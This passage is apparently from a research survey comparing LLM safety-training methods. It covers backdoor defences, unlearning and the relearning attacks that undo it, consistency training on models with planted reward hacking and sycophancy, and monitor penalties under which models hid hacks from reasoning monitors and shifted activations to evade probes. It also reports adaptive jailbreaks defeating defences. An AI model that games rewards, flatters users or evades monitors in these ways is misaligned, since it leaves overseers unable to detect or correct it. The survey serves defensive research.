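*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences against backdoors planted in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests when triggered by a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The table gives the share of triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

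| Defence | Harm information | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| CROW | None | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Harmful requests and refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| BEEAR | Harmful requests, refusals and "Sure" | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | Harmful answers as well | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Against every trigger, protection was better when the defence had more information about the harm. But BEEAR's 8% attack success rate came with a fall in the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The test counted anything except a recognisable refusal as a success for the attacker, so the model was still refusing requests, and it may have been refusing ordinary ones too.

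To weaken an unknown backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues propose planting a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, using 200 harmful requests with harmful answers, then training the model to refuse when that trigger is present. This weakens the unknown backdoor because both backdoors change the activations in similar directions. Even for different kinds of trigger, the cosine similarity between these changes was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 in the middle and later layers. The method depends on knowing what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

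Bouger and colleagues found a similar limit with harmless backdoors. Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also removed a backdoor that switched it to French. The French backdoor remained almost intact, however, when the model was trained to ignore a trigger that made it output "MY NAME IS BOB". Training against a known trigger can therefore help against others, but a developer can't tell which ones.

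*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for CROW, also on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaged over three datasets and three kinds of trigger, the attack success rate was 16% after CROW and 17% after BEEAR. One of the datasets was the harmful-request data from Sheshadri and colleagues, so the purpose of the backdoors does not fully explain the conflict with Iwahana and colleagues. A different α might explain it, given how sensitive CROW is to that setting.

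Those averages cover only *dirty-label* backdoors, for which the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels, such as by adding a phrase to negative film reviews and marking them as positive. In a *clean-label* backdoor, the attacker adds the phrase only to positive reviews and leaves their correct labels alone, and the model still learns to link the phrase with praise. CROW and BEEAR both left clean-label backdoors working about 90% of the time.

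Zeng, Niu and colleagues looked for the reason using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. In their example, roughly half of the most important features for dirty-label backdoors were active mainly when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger. Clean-label backdoors relied more on features that the model also used for normal text. A perturbation that imitates an abnormal internal state is unlikely to find such a backdoor. This fits the image experiments of Casper and colleagues, where LAT had almost no advantage against backdoors with natural features.

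*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a further test of BEEAR, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. BEEAR cut a backdoor's success rate from 52% to 0% on Qwen-4B, but only from 88% to 55% on Llama-3B and hardly at all on Llama-1B. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3B, BEEAR strengthened a backdoor that had barely worked and raised the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench by 20 percentage points. The survey suggests that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because it trains on the model's own refusals. The survey also cites EmbedX, an attack that constrains the trigger's effect on the embeddings to make it harder to detect. BEEAR reduced EmbedX's success rate only from 100% to 82%.

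The main tests of LAT, BEEAR and CROW used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The methods could work less well on frontier models, because *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that larger models may better retain rare associations through later training.

### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

A backdoored model behaves badly on certain prompts, but a model with dangerous knowledge can be a risk even if it behaves well on every prompt, because someone who can change its weights may be able to extract the knowledge. Refusal training suppresses harmful answers but leaves the knowledge in place. *Unlearning* tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model could not supply it even if it stopped refusing.

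Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. The first, gradient ascent, trains the model to do poorly at predicting the *forget set*, a collection of dangerous text. The second, representation misdirection (RMU), trains the model to turn its activations for that text into a fixed random vector while leaving other activations unchanged. With both methods, the LAT adversary perturbed the activations to help the model predict the forget set again, and the model was trained to unlearn the text despite these perturbations. The researchers measured the model's remaining knowledge with WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions to test for biology and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

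LAT made both gradient ascent and RMU more effective. The original model scored 62.5% on biology, where random guessing would score 25%. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 37% without LAT and 27% with it. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score from 28% to 24%, and general ability declined by one or two points.

The researchers then took two examples from the forget set and trained the model on them repeatedly, for up to 20 steps. These are the highest scores it reached:

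| Training | Biology after retraining | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without unlearning or retraining | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Retraining on two examples almost completely undid unlearning by gradient ascent. On average, retraining restored 59.9% of the performance lost to unlearning when LAT was used, compared with 74.7% when it wasn't. The biology results for RMU varied so much between runs that the difference LAT made there may be due to chance.

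Two passages of text cannot contain the answers to a thousand questions about biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes even clearer evidence from two attacks that supplied no biology. One fine-tuned an RMU model on ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject, which restored most of its hazardous abilities. The other removed certain directions from the residual stream without changing any weights, which brought the biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. According to the survey, the researchers who ran these attacks concluded that existing unlearning methods mainly hide knowledge, much as safety fine-tuning does.

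Attackers may also have more than two examples. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by fully retraining the models on biology data that was separate from the test questions. With enough searching over learning rates, the attack succeeded against all of them. This doesn't prove that the models had kept the knowledge, because the data could have taught it to them again. But for a developer who publishes the model's weights, the result is just as bad as if they had kept it.

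### Perturbing the weights

An attacker who retrains a model changes its weights, so developers have tried to prepare for this by perturbing the weights during training. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the most damaging small change *v*:

min over θ of max over ‖*v*‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(θ + *v*)

This has the same form as untargeted LAT, but it perturbs the weights instead of the activations. SAM needs no harm information when *L* is the loss on ordinary text. But to protect unlearning, *L* has to measure how well the model has forgotten, which requires a forget set.

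*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that SAM made unlearning considerably more resistant to retraining, and also to jailbreaks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) retested SAM and found that it reduced relearning only slightly and only in some settings. These gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of usefulness in the model.

A newer method called BECON did better in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). After standard unlearning and then retraining on 60 examples, Zephyr-7B answered 63% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 36% when BECON was added. BECON also trains on the forget set, and retraining on 60 examples is a much milder attack than full retraining.

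Related defences protect refusals instead of unlearning. They are meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, compared two of them on Llama-2-7B. Vaccine perturbs the outputs of the attention modules while the model learns to refuse, so it needs harmful requests and refusals. Booster perturbs the weights and needs harmful training examples as well. At each update, it takes a trial step in the direction an attacker would take and measures how much this lowers the loss on harmful answers. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0, for example, an attacker would make fast progress, so training adjusts the weights so that the same step would lower the loss by less.

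After a harmful fine-tuning attack, the model trained with Booster alone refused most often, at 50%. Combining the two methods produced the least harmful content, according to OpenAI's moderation tool. But Akram and colleagues used only ten test prompts and one training run per setting, so the 50% is five refusals, and the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

An attacker may not need harmful data either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack that overfits a model to ten harmless questions and answers on subjects such as building birdhouses. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 74% to 6% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Booster's trial steps imitate training on harmful answers, so they may not prepare a model for this kind of attack.

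## What happens when the harmful behaviour is the model's normal behaviour?

A backdoored model behaves well until its trigger appears, so perturbation training has some good behaviour to preserve. Other models flatter users or cheat at tasks in ordinary use. Training such a model to behave the same under perturbation can leave the fault unchanged, or even make it more consistent.

### Two models with the same penalty

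Suppose two models receive a harmful request. The first refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, whatever perturbation an adversary applies. The second complies with probability 0.99 and refuses with probability 0.01, also under every perturbation. Each model's output is the same with and without the perturbation, so in both cases the KL penalty from virtual adversarial training is

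0.99 × log(0.99/0.99) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.01) = 0.

The penalty is already at its minimum for both models, so training on it changes neither. The refusal loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, for the first model and −log 0.01, or about 4.61, for the second. It distinguishes them because somebody has specified refusal as the right answer.

A consistency penalty can make a harmful model worse if perturbations reduce its harmful behaviour. Suppose the model complies with 90% of plain harmful requests but only 50% of perturbed ones. Because the penalty uses the plain output as the target, it pushes compliance with perturbed requests from 50% up towards 90%.

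This problem affects methods that take their target from the model itself, including consistency training. To avoid it, someone has to specify good behaviour, either by supplying good answers, as in untargeted LAT, or by instructing a frozen copy of the model to refuse, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues did.

### When bad behaviour is fragile

Consistency training can still help if the misbehaviour is unstable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested multi-view consistency, which gives a model the same question in three formats. The method keeps the answer to the ordinary format only if at least one of the other two answers agrees with it, then fine-tunes the model on the kept answers.

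Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its answers, independently in each format, and any two bad answers agree with each other. About 9% of the kept answers will be bad. If the model misbehaves 80% of the time, the figure is 91%. But if every bad answer is different, none will agree with another, so all the kept answers will be good even if the model misbehaves 80% of the time. The effect may therefore depend on how varied the misbehaviour is as well as how common it is.

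### What happened to 108 misaligned models

Africa and Mani, whose work also appeared under the title *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, planted four faults in seven open models. They made five versions of each fault in each of the five smaller models (7 to 20 billion parameters) and one version of each in the two 70-billion-parameter models, for a total of 108 misaligned models.

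*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. The starting rates below are averages measured before consistency training.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What they measured | Starting rate |
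|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Examples of cheating on coding tasks | Cheating on 24 tasks, such as choosing a lenient grader | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | Harmful answers to 56 open-ended questions, according to GPT-4o | 18% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it | Agreement with wrong answers | 78% |
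| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which only positive ones mentioned the ambiance | Use of the same shortcut on reviews where it fails | 40% |

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five have the model write new answers to prompts it has not trained on, then fine-tune it on the results. The other two are BCT and ACT. The table shows the average change in each fault for the smaller models, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements. The last row is a control in which the model trained on its own answers without scoring, comparison or revision.

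| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Best of three decoding methods | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +2.5 |
| Draft, then revision | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 | +0.1 |
| Answers with the model's own score | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 | −2.7 |
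| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 | −13.2 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 | +9.5 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which each fault became less common. Across all seven methods and both model sizes, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, and spurious correlations fell in half of runs, as expected by chance.

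Reward hacking and sycophancy started at nearly the same rate but moved in opposite directions, so the starting rate cannot explain the difference. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle while sycophancy is coherent. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, whereas the hacks varied widely. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model also differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is weaker evidence, because two models may differ in how well they cheat without either being unstable.

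BCT and ACT had the largest effects, but these results need the most caution because the trained models may have been too impaired to carry out a hack. Their average MMLU scores were 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's averages by method and by base model conflict, so it is unclear how much BCT and ACT lowered the scores.

Both methods reduced sycophancy in the ordinary models that Irpan and colleagues tested. Africa and Mani explain that their own models were already sycophantic by default, so the answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. However, their example of a plain prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no opinion to agree with. The loss of ability may be part of the explanation.

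Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence that the model's default behaviour matters. The five methods that generate new answers raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the Instruct version, which had already been trained on human feedback. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both versions.

### Why the training changed behaviour

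Some of the methods choose the answer with the highest score, so Africa and Mani first considered whether this selection caused the changes. They prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, choosing the highest-scoring of *k* independent answers increases misalignment, and increases it more as *k* grows. Selection reduces misalignment if the probability of misalignment falls as the score rises.

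For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low score. Suppose also that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are bad. A random answer is then bad 50% of the time. The higher-scoring of two random answers has a high score 75% of the time, so it is bad 55% of the time. The highest-scoring of eight is bad almost 60% of the time.

The measurements did not fit this explanation. In most cases, η varied by less than 10 percentage points across the range of scores. When the researchers varied *k* for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, training on a single answer worked about as well as choosing among up to 16.

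They therefore attribute most of the effect to a shift in the training data. The labelling step produces a different mix of answers from the one the model would normally write. Some difference is necessary for any systematic change, because the expected gradient is zero when a model trains on random samples from its own distribution. Always taking the most likely next token, sampling less randomly, and adding a revision step all change the mix.

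The control, which trained models on answers generated by always choosing the most likely token, supports this account. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, while sycophancy hardly changed on average. Scoring and revision therefore seem to contribute to the rise in sycophancy. However, most of the other methods also sampled more randomly than the control, and only multi-view consistency differed from it significantly.

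The control may have reduced hacking for much the same reason that disagreement between formats can. If a model cheats 76% of the time but in many different ways, its single most likely answer could still be honest. But if it flatters 78% of the time in nearly the same words, its most likely answer is flattery. Africa and Mani say the causes are not yet fully explained.

The pattern also changed with model size. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. The researchers suggest that larger models cheat more coherently. The result is preliminary because there was only one run for each combination of model and method, but it is a reason not to rely on tests of small models.

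Reducing one fault did not make the models safer in general. Their average StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Targeted training specifies which behaviour is wrong, but it can penalise only what the developer detects. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

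According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

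In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It does not suggest that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because reinforcement learning can produce that by itself. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

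### Penalising the answers

Penalising the model's answers targets the behaviour more directly. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a loophole. The model wrote no reasoning, so the penalties could apply only to its answers.

The first task was a medical chat in which each patient suggested a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions were wrong. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistake. The second task was to write short biographies, and the model could raise its score by inventing facts. The third was a coding task in which the model could replace the function that ran the tests.

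Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor. One was a larger language model acting as a judge, which was given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In the simple version, the model lost points whenever the monitor flagged an answer. The table shows the percentage-point change in hacking compared with no monitor.

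| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat (sycophancy) | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat (sycophancy) | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies (invented facts) | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies (invented facts) | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the improved version, the monitors flagged more answers and some of the problems were easier. Wong and colleagues also used a stronger judge, and with the probe they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. Both improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe but did not fall with the judge.

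This success is not directly comparable with Africa and Mani's results. Wong and colleagues applied the monitors from the start, while the model was learning to flatter. Africa and Mani tried to change models that already flattered, which may be harder.

In the coding task, simple penalties failed to stop most runs from learning to hack. When the judge supplied the penalty, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly less likely to recognise a hack. When the probe supplied it, the model first used hacks that the probe already missed, and its activations later changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

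A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their errors at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. The rewards partly explain this. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, but a 90% accurate monitor deducted 3 of them nine times out of ten, leaving 0.8 on average. Honest attempts averaged more, about 1.25, even after false alarms. Random errors also gave the model no pattern to exploit, whereas a real monitor tends to repeat its mistakes, so a model can learn to produce the hacks the monitor misses.

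Runs were also less likely to learn to hack when honest attempts earned rewards more often. Without a monitor, every run learned to hack on the hardest coding problems, but only 60% did on an easier set. Wong and colleagues warn that none of their methods fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance. They studied one small model and loopholes they already knew about, and production training is likely to contain more varied loopholes.

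### Deception and the missing comparison

Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. They expect it to be coherent and goal-directed, like the faults that consistency training tended to strengthen. Penalising the deception that a monitor catches carries a different risk, because it favours deception that the monitor misses. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help developers address the trait's cause instead of its visible signs.

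The two main studies also do not compare perturbation training with penalties for specific behaviours. None of the seven methods that Africa and Mani tested uses noise or an adversary that perturbs activations, and Wong and colleagues compared monitors and task designs but no perturbation methods. To compare the two approaches on ingrained misbehaviour, researchers would have to start with a model that already cheats or flatters, then train one copy under perturbations and another with penalties for that behaviour.

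## How well does each approach hold against attacks absent from training?

Researchers often report that a defence generalises, but the claim depends on what was new in the test. A model that has learned to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions might face:

- a new harmful request, such as one about a nerve agent
- a new type of attack, such as a coded message when training included only role-play
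- a new kind of misbehaviour, such as sabotaging a task
- an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

Success on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. For example, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) trained on harmful behaviours from HarmBench and tested on 100 from a separate collection, JailbreakBench, so the requests were new. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used a much harder test, choosing and tuning an attack for each of 12 published defences.

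In the table, "rerun" means the researchers ran an existing attack against the defended model without redesigning it for the defence. A dash means the test does not apply or the study did not isolate it.

| Study | New requests | New attack types | New misbehaviour | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes, hidden backdoors | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreak tests | Yes | Yes | No | Rerun |
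| Irpan and colleagues | Yes | Mixed with familiar types | No | No |
| Han and colleagues, jailbreak tests | Yes | No | No | Attacker trained against each model |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Rerun |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Three of five | No | Rerun |
| *AttentionSwitch* | Yes | Six of nine | No | Rerun |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Rerun |
| Assogba and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Rerun, on some defences |
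| Nasr and colleagues | – | Yes | No | Yes |

There is almost no evidence on new kinds of misbehaviour, although unforeseen failures are the main reason to want generic robustness. The jailbreak studies all measure the same fault, giving harmful help. Studies of several faults together have had mixed results. For instance, when Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma not to become distressed, jailbreaks succeeded much more often.

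### Why narrow training data leave gaps

An adversarially trained model may refuse a request that carries an elaborate attack string, then answer the same request when a user puts it in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. Hu and colleagues explain this with two averages. Developers want a low *population risk*, which is the average worst-case loss over all the harmful prompts and answers that occur in real language:

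*R*(population) = average over real pairs (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) ]

Training lowers the same average over a small dataset. The perturbation δ covers a region around each training prompt, and a stronger adversary searches that region more thoroughly. If the past-tense version of a prompt lies outside every such region, a better search doesn't help, and developers need more varied training prompts instead.

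Hu and colleagues get these prompts from a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they can easily continue a prompt with an answer but can't easily work backwards. A diffusion model learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Given a harmful answer, it can fill in many prompts that might have led to it. The method, *distributional adversarial training* (DAT), works as follows:

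1. Take 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, each with a compliant answer.
2. Have the diffusion model LLaDA-8B write 1,000 prompts for each answer.
3. Try these prompts on the model to be trained, and keep the 16 per behaviour that StrongREJECT scores as most harmful.
4. Train on the resulting 1,600 prompts with the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues, plus a KL term on ordinary conversations.

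DAT therefore uses harmful answers, generated attack prompts, refusals and a grader, which puts it near the top of the ranking by harm information.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts. Suppose that the loss never exceeds *M* in size, and that the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average. They measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. Then

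|*R*(population) − *R*(generated)| ≤ 2*M*ε.

If *M* is 1 and ε is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. But the proof takes ε as given, and the real procedure does not meet the proof's assumptions. Step 3 keeps only the most effective prompts, which changes their distribution, and the training loss contains logarithms with no upper limit.

### What distributional adversarial training achieved

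The table gives the percentage of the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a request, and "inpainting" uses prompts that the diffusion model wrote. The "any attack" column also counts repeated plain requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
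|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66% |
| Embedding attacks | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46% |
| Targeted LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67% |
| Varied prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54% |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46% |

DAT had by far the lowest rate for any attack. MixAT, which combines text attacks with embedding attacks, had the second lowest, at 77%. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the rate was 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT. Circuit breakers look best on harmless prompts, but their training data included XSTest, so that result isn't comparable with the others.

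Nearly all of DAT's lead comes from the inpainting attack. Training on embedding attacks alone did about as well on GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. The inpainting prompts come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data, so they test DAT on new requests under a familiar attack. None of the five attacks puts requests in the past tense or translates them, although failures on those two kinds of rewording motivated DAT.

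Comparing DAT with the version without perturbations is more informative about generic robustness. Both versions were trained on varied harmful prompts, and neither was trained on GCG, PAIR or Best-of-N. Adding perturbations cut the success rate of Best-of-N from 88% to 0%, GCG from 20% to 8% and PAIR from 13% to 8%. It also made inpainting succeed somewhat more often and the model answer fewer harmless prompts. Perturbations can evidently protect against attacks that training on a broad set of prompts misses. However, these perturbations were aimed at specified harmful answers, so the result doesn't show that perturbations without harm information would do the same.

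The quality of the added prompts mattered as well as their number. As Hu and colleagues increased the prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. But when they trained the model on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, the success rate was 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt per behaviour.

DAT may also teach a model one particular refusal more than it teaches the model to refuse in general. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests from the DAT-trained Qwen model, and 99.7% of them were identical. They also found that DAT had made the model's own stock refusal more likely after such requests than before training, and refusals worded differently far less likely. This could help explain why the model's output often broke down after a compliant opening.

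### Harmful requests or attack examples?

DAT needs many attack prompts, but *AttentionSwitch* got strong protection by rescaling a fifth of a model's attention heads after training on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. To find out which examples mattered, the researchers trained the defence separately on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and requests with GCG strings, and compared these versions with one trained on five of each. The table shows averages over five models and nine attack types, with 235 test prompts for each attack.

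| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| GCG strings | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Five of each | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain harmful requests, without any attack examples, reduced the share of attacks that got through from 28.8% to 3.6%. This suggests that a developer needs harmful requests more than a library of attacks. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone reduced it more, to 1.7%, but the models answered slightly fewer ordinary requests.

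All five models already refused many harmful requests, and the refusals used in training came from the models themselves. The experiment therefore shows that training on a few plain requests can extend existing refusals to new attack types. The way the method changes the model also matters, because models given standard fine-tuning on 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests.

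### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

In many chat models, an attacker who has the weights can stop most refusals without a clever prompt by removing the refusal feature, the direction that ReFAT removes during training. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how LAT affects this weakness. They used Casper and colleagues' code to train two versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, one with perturbed embeddings and one with perturbed activations at the fourth layer.

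They calculated this direction for each model from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They then removed it throughout the model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. The version trained on perturbed embeddings refused 38%, the original model 20% and the LAT version 17%. LAT was clearly worse than embedding training here. The confidence intervals for LAT and the original model overlap, so LAT may not have weakened the model.

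The LAT version held up better when the researchers removed a direction calculated from the original model, which resembles preparing an attack on one model and using it on another. But of the directions tested, the one calculated from the LAT version did the most damage to each of the three models.

LAT concentrated the model's representation of refusal in fewer directions, which gives an attacker a better target. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, making it harder to remove. They used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT version, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training.

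The finding matters mainly for models with published weights, because a user who can only type prompts cannot delete a direction. It also comes from one small model and an untargeted adversary. Targeted LAT may change the representation differently.

### LAT in other researchers' hands

Assogba and colleagues compared LAT with circuit breakers and several methods that adjust activations while the model is in use. They trained LAT on Sheshadri and colleagues' data, which contain no jailbreak texts, and tested it on 12 types of jailbreak. The safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, so higher is better. Instruction following is the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer. Arrows show the change from the original model.

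| Model | Safety with LAT | Instruction following with LAT | MMLU with LAT | Safety with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 74.3 |

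LAT transferred well to the new jailbreaks and was safer than circuit breakers on three of the four models. But the safer it made a model, the worse the model became at following instructions. The Llama model scored almost perfectly on safety but could barely follow instructions, so part of its safety probably comes from being unable to carry out requests in general. MMLU would have missed most of this damage, as it did in the over-refusal tests.

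These results are much worse than those Sheshadri and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B. Assogba and colleagues report one set of LAT settings for all four models, though they adjusted circuit breakers for individual models. Tuning LAT for each model might have given a better balance.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Many benchmarks use a fixed set of attack prompts developed against an undefended model. *AttentionSwitch* shows how much this can overstate a defence's robustness. The undefended models score the same in its fixed and adaptive tests, so the fixed GCG and PAIR prompts were evidently developed against those models. The version trained on plain requests rejected 94.7% of the fixed prompts on average, but 85.2% when the researchers reran both attacks against the defended models, so almost three times as many attacks got through.

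Some falls were larger than the average. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defended model rejected 98.3% of the fixed PAIR prompts but only 78.3% of those that PAIR wrote for it. The undefended model rejected 71.5%. Most of the apparent protection against PAIR disappeared, even though nobody had redesigned the standard attack.

An attack's success also depends on the effort put into it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the defences with a stronger version of PAIR than Hu and colleagues had used. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PAIR's success rate rose from 8% to 38% against DAT, from 15% to 56% against targeted LAT and from 9% to 48% against circuit breakers. The rate at which at least one attack succeeded against DAT was also higher in the retest, by 11 points on Llama and 26 on Qwen.

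Nasr and colleagues went further by choosing the method most likely to defeat each defence and giving it a large computing budget. They bypassed all 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Three of the 12 rely on training:

| Defence | Intended protection | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% of attacks succeeded |
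| StruQ | Instructions hidden in data the model reads | Attacks succeeded in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | The same, for models working as agents | Success rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% |

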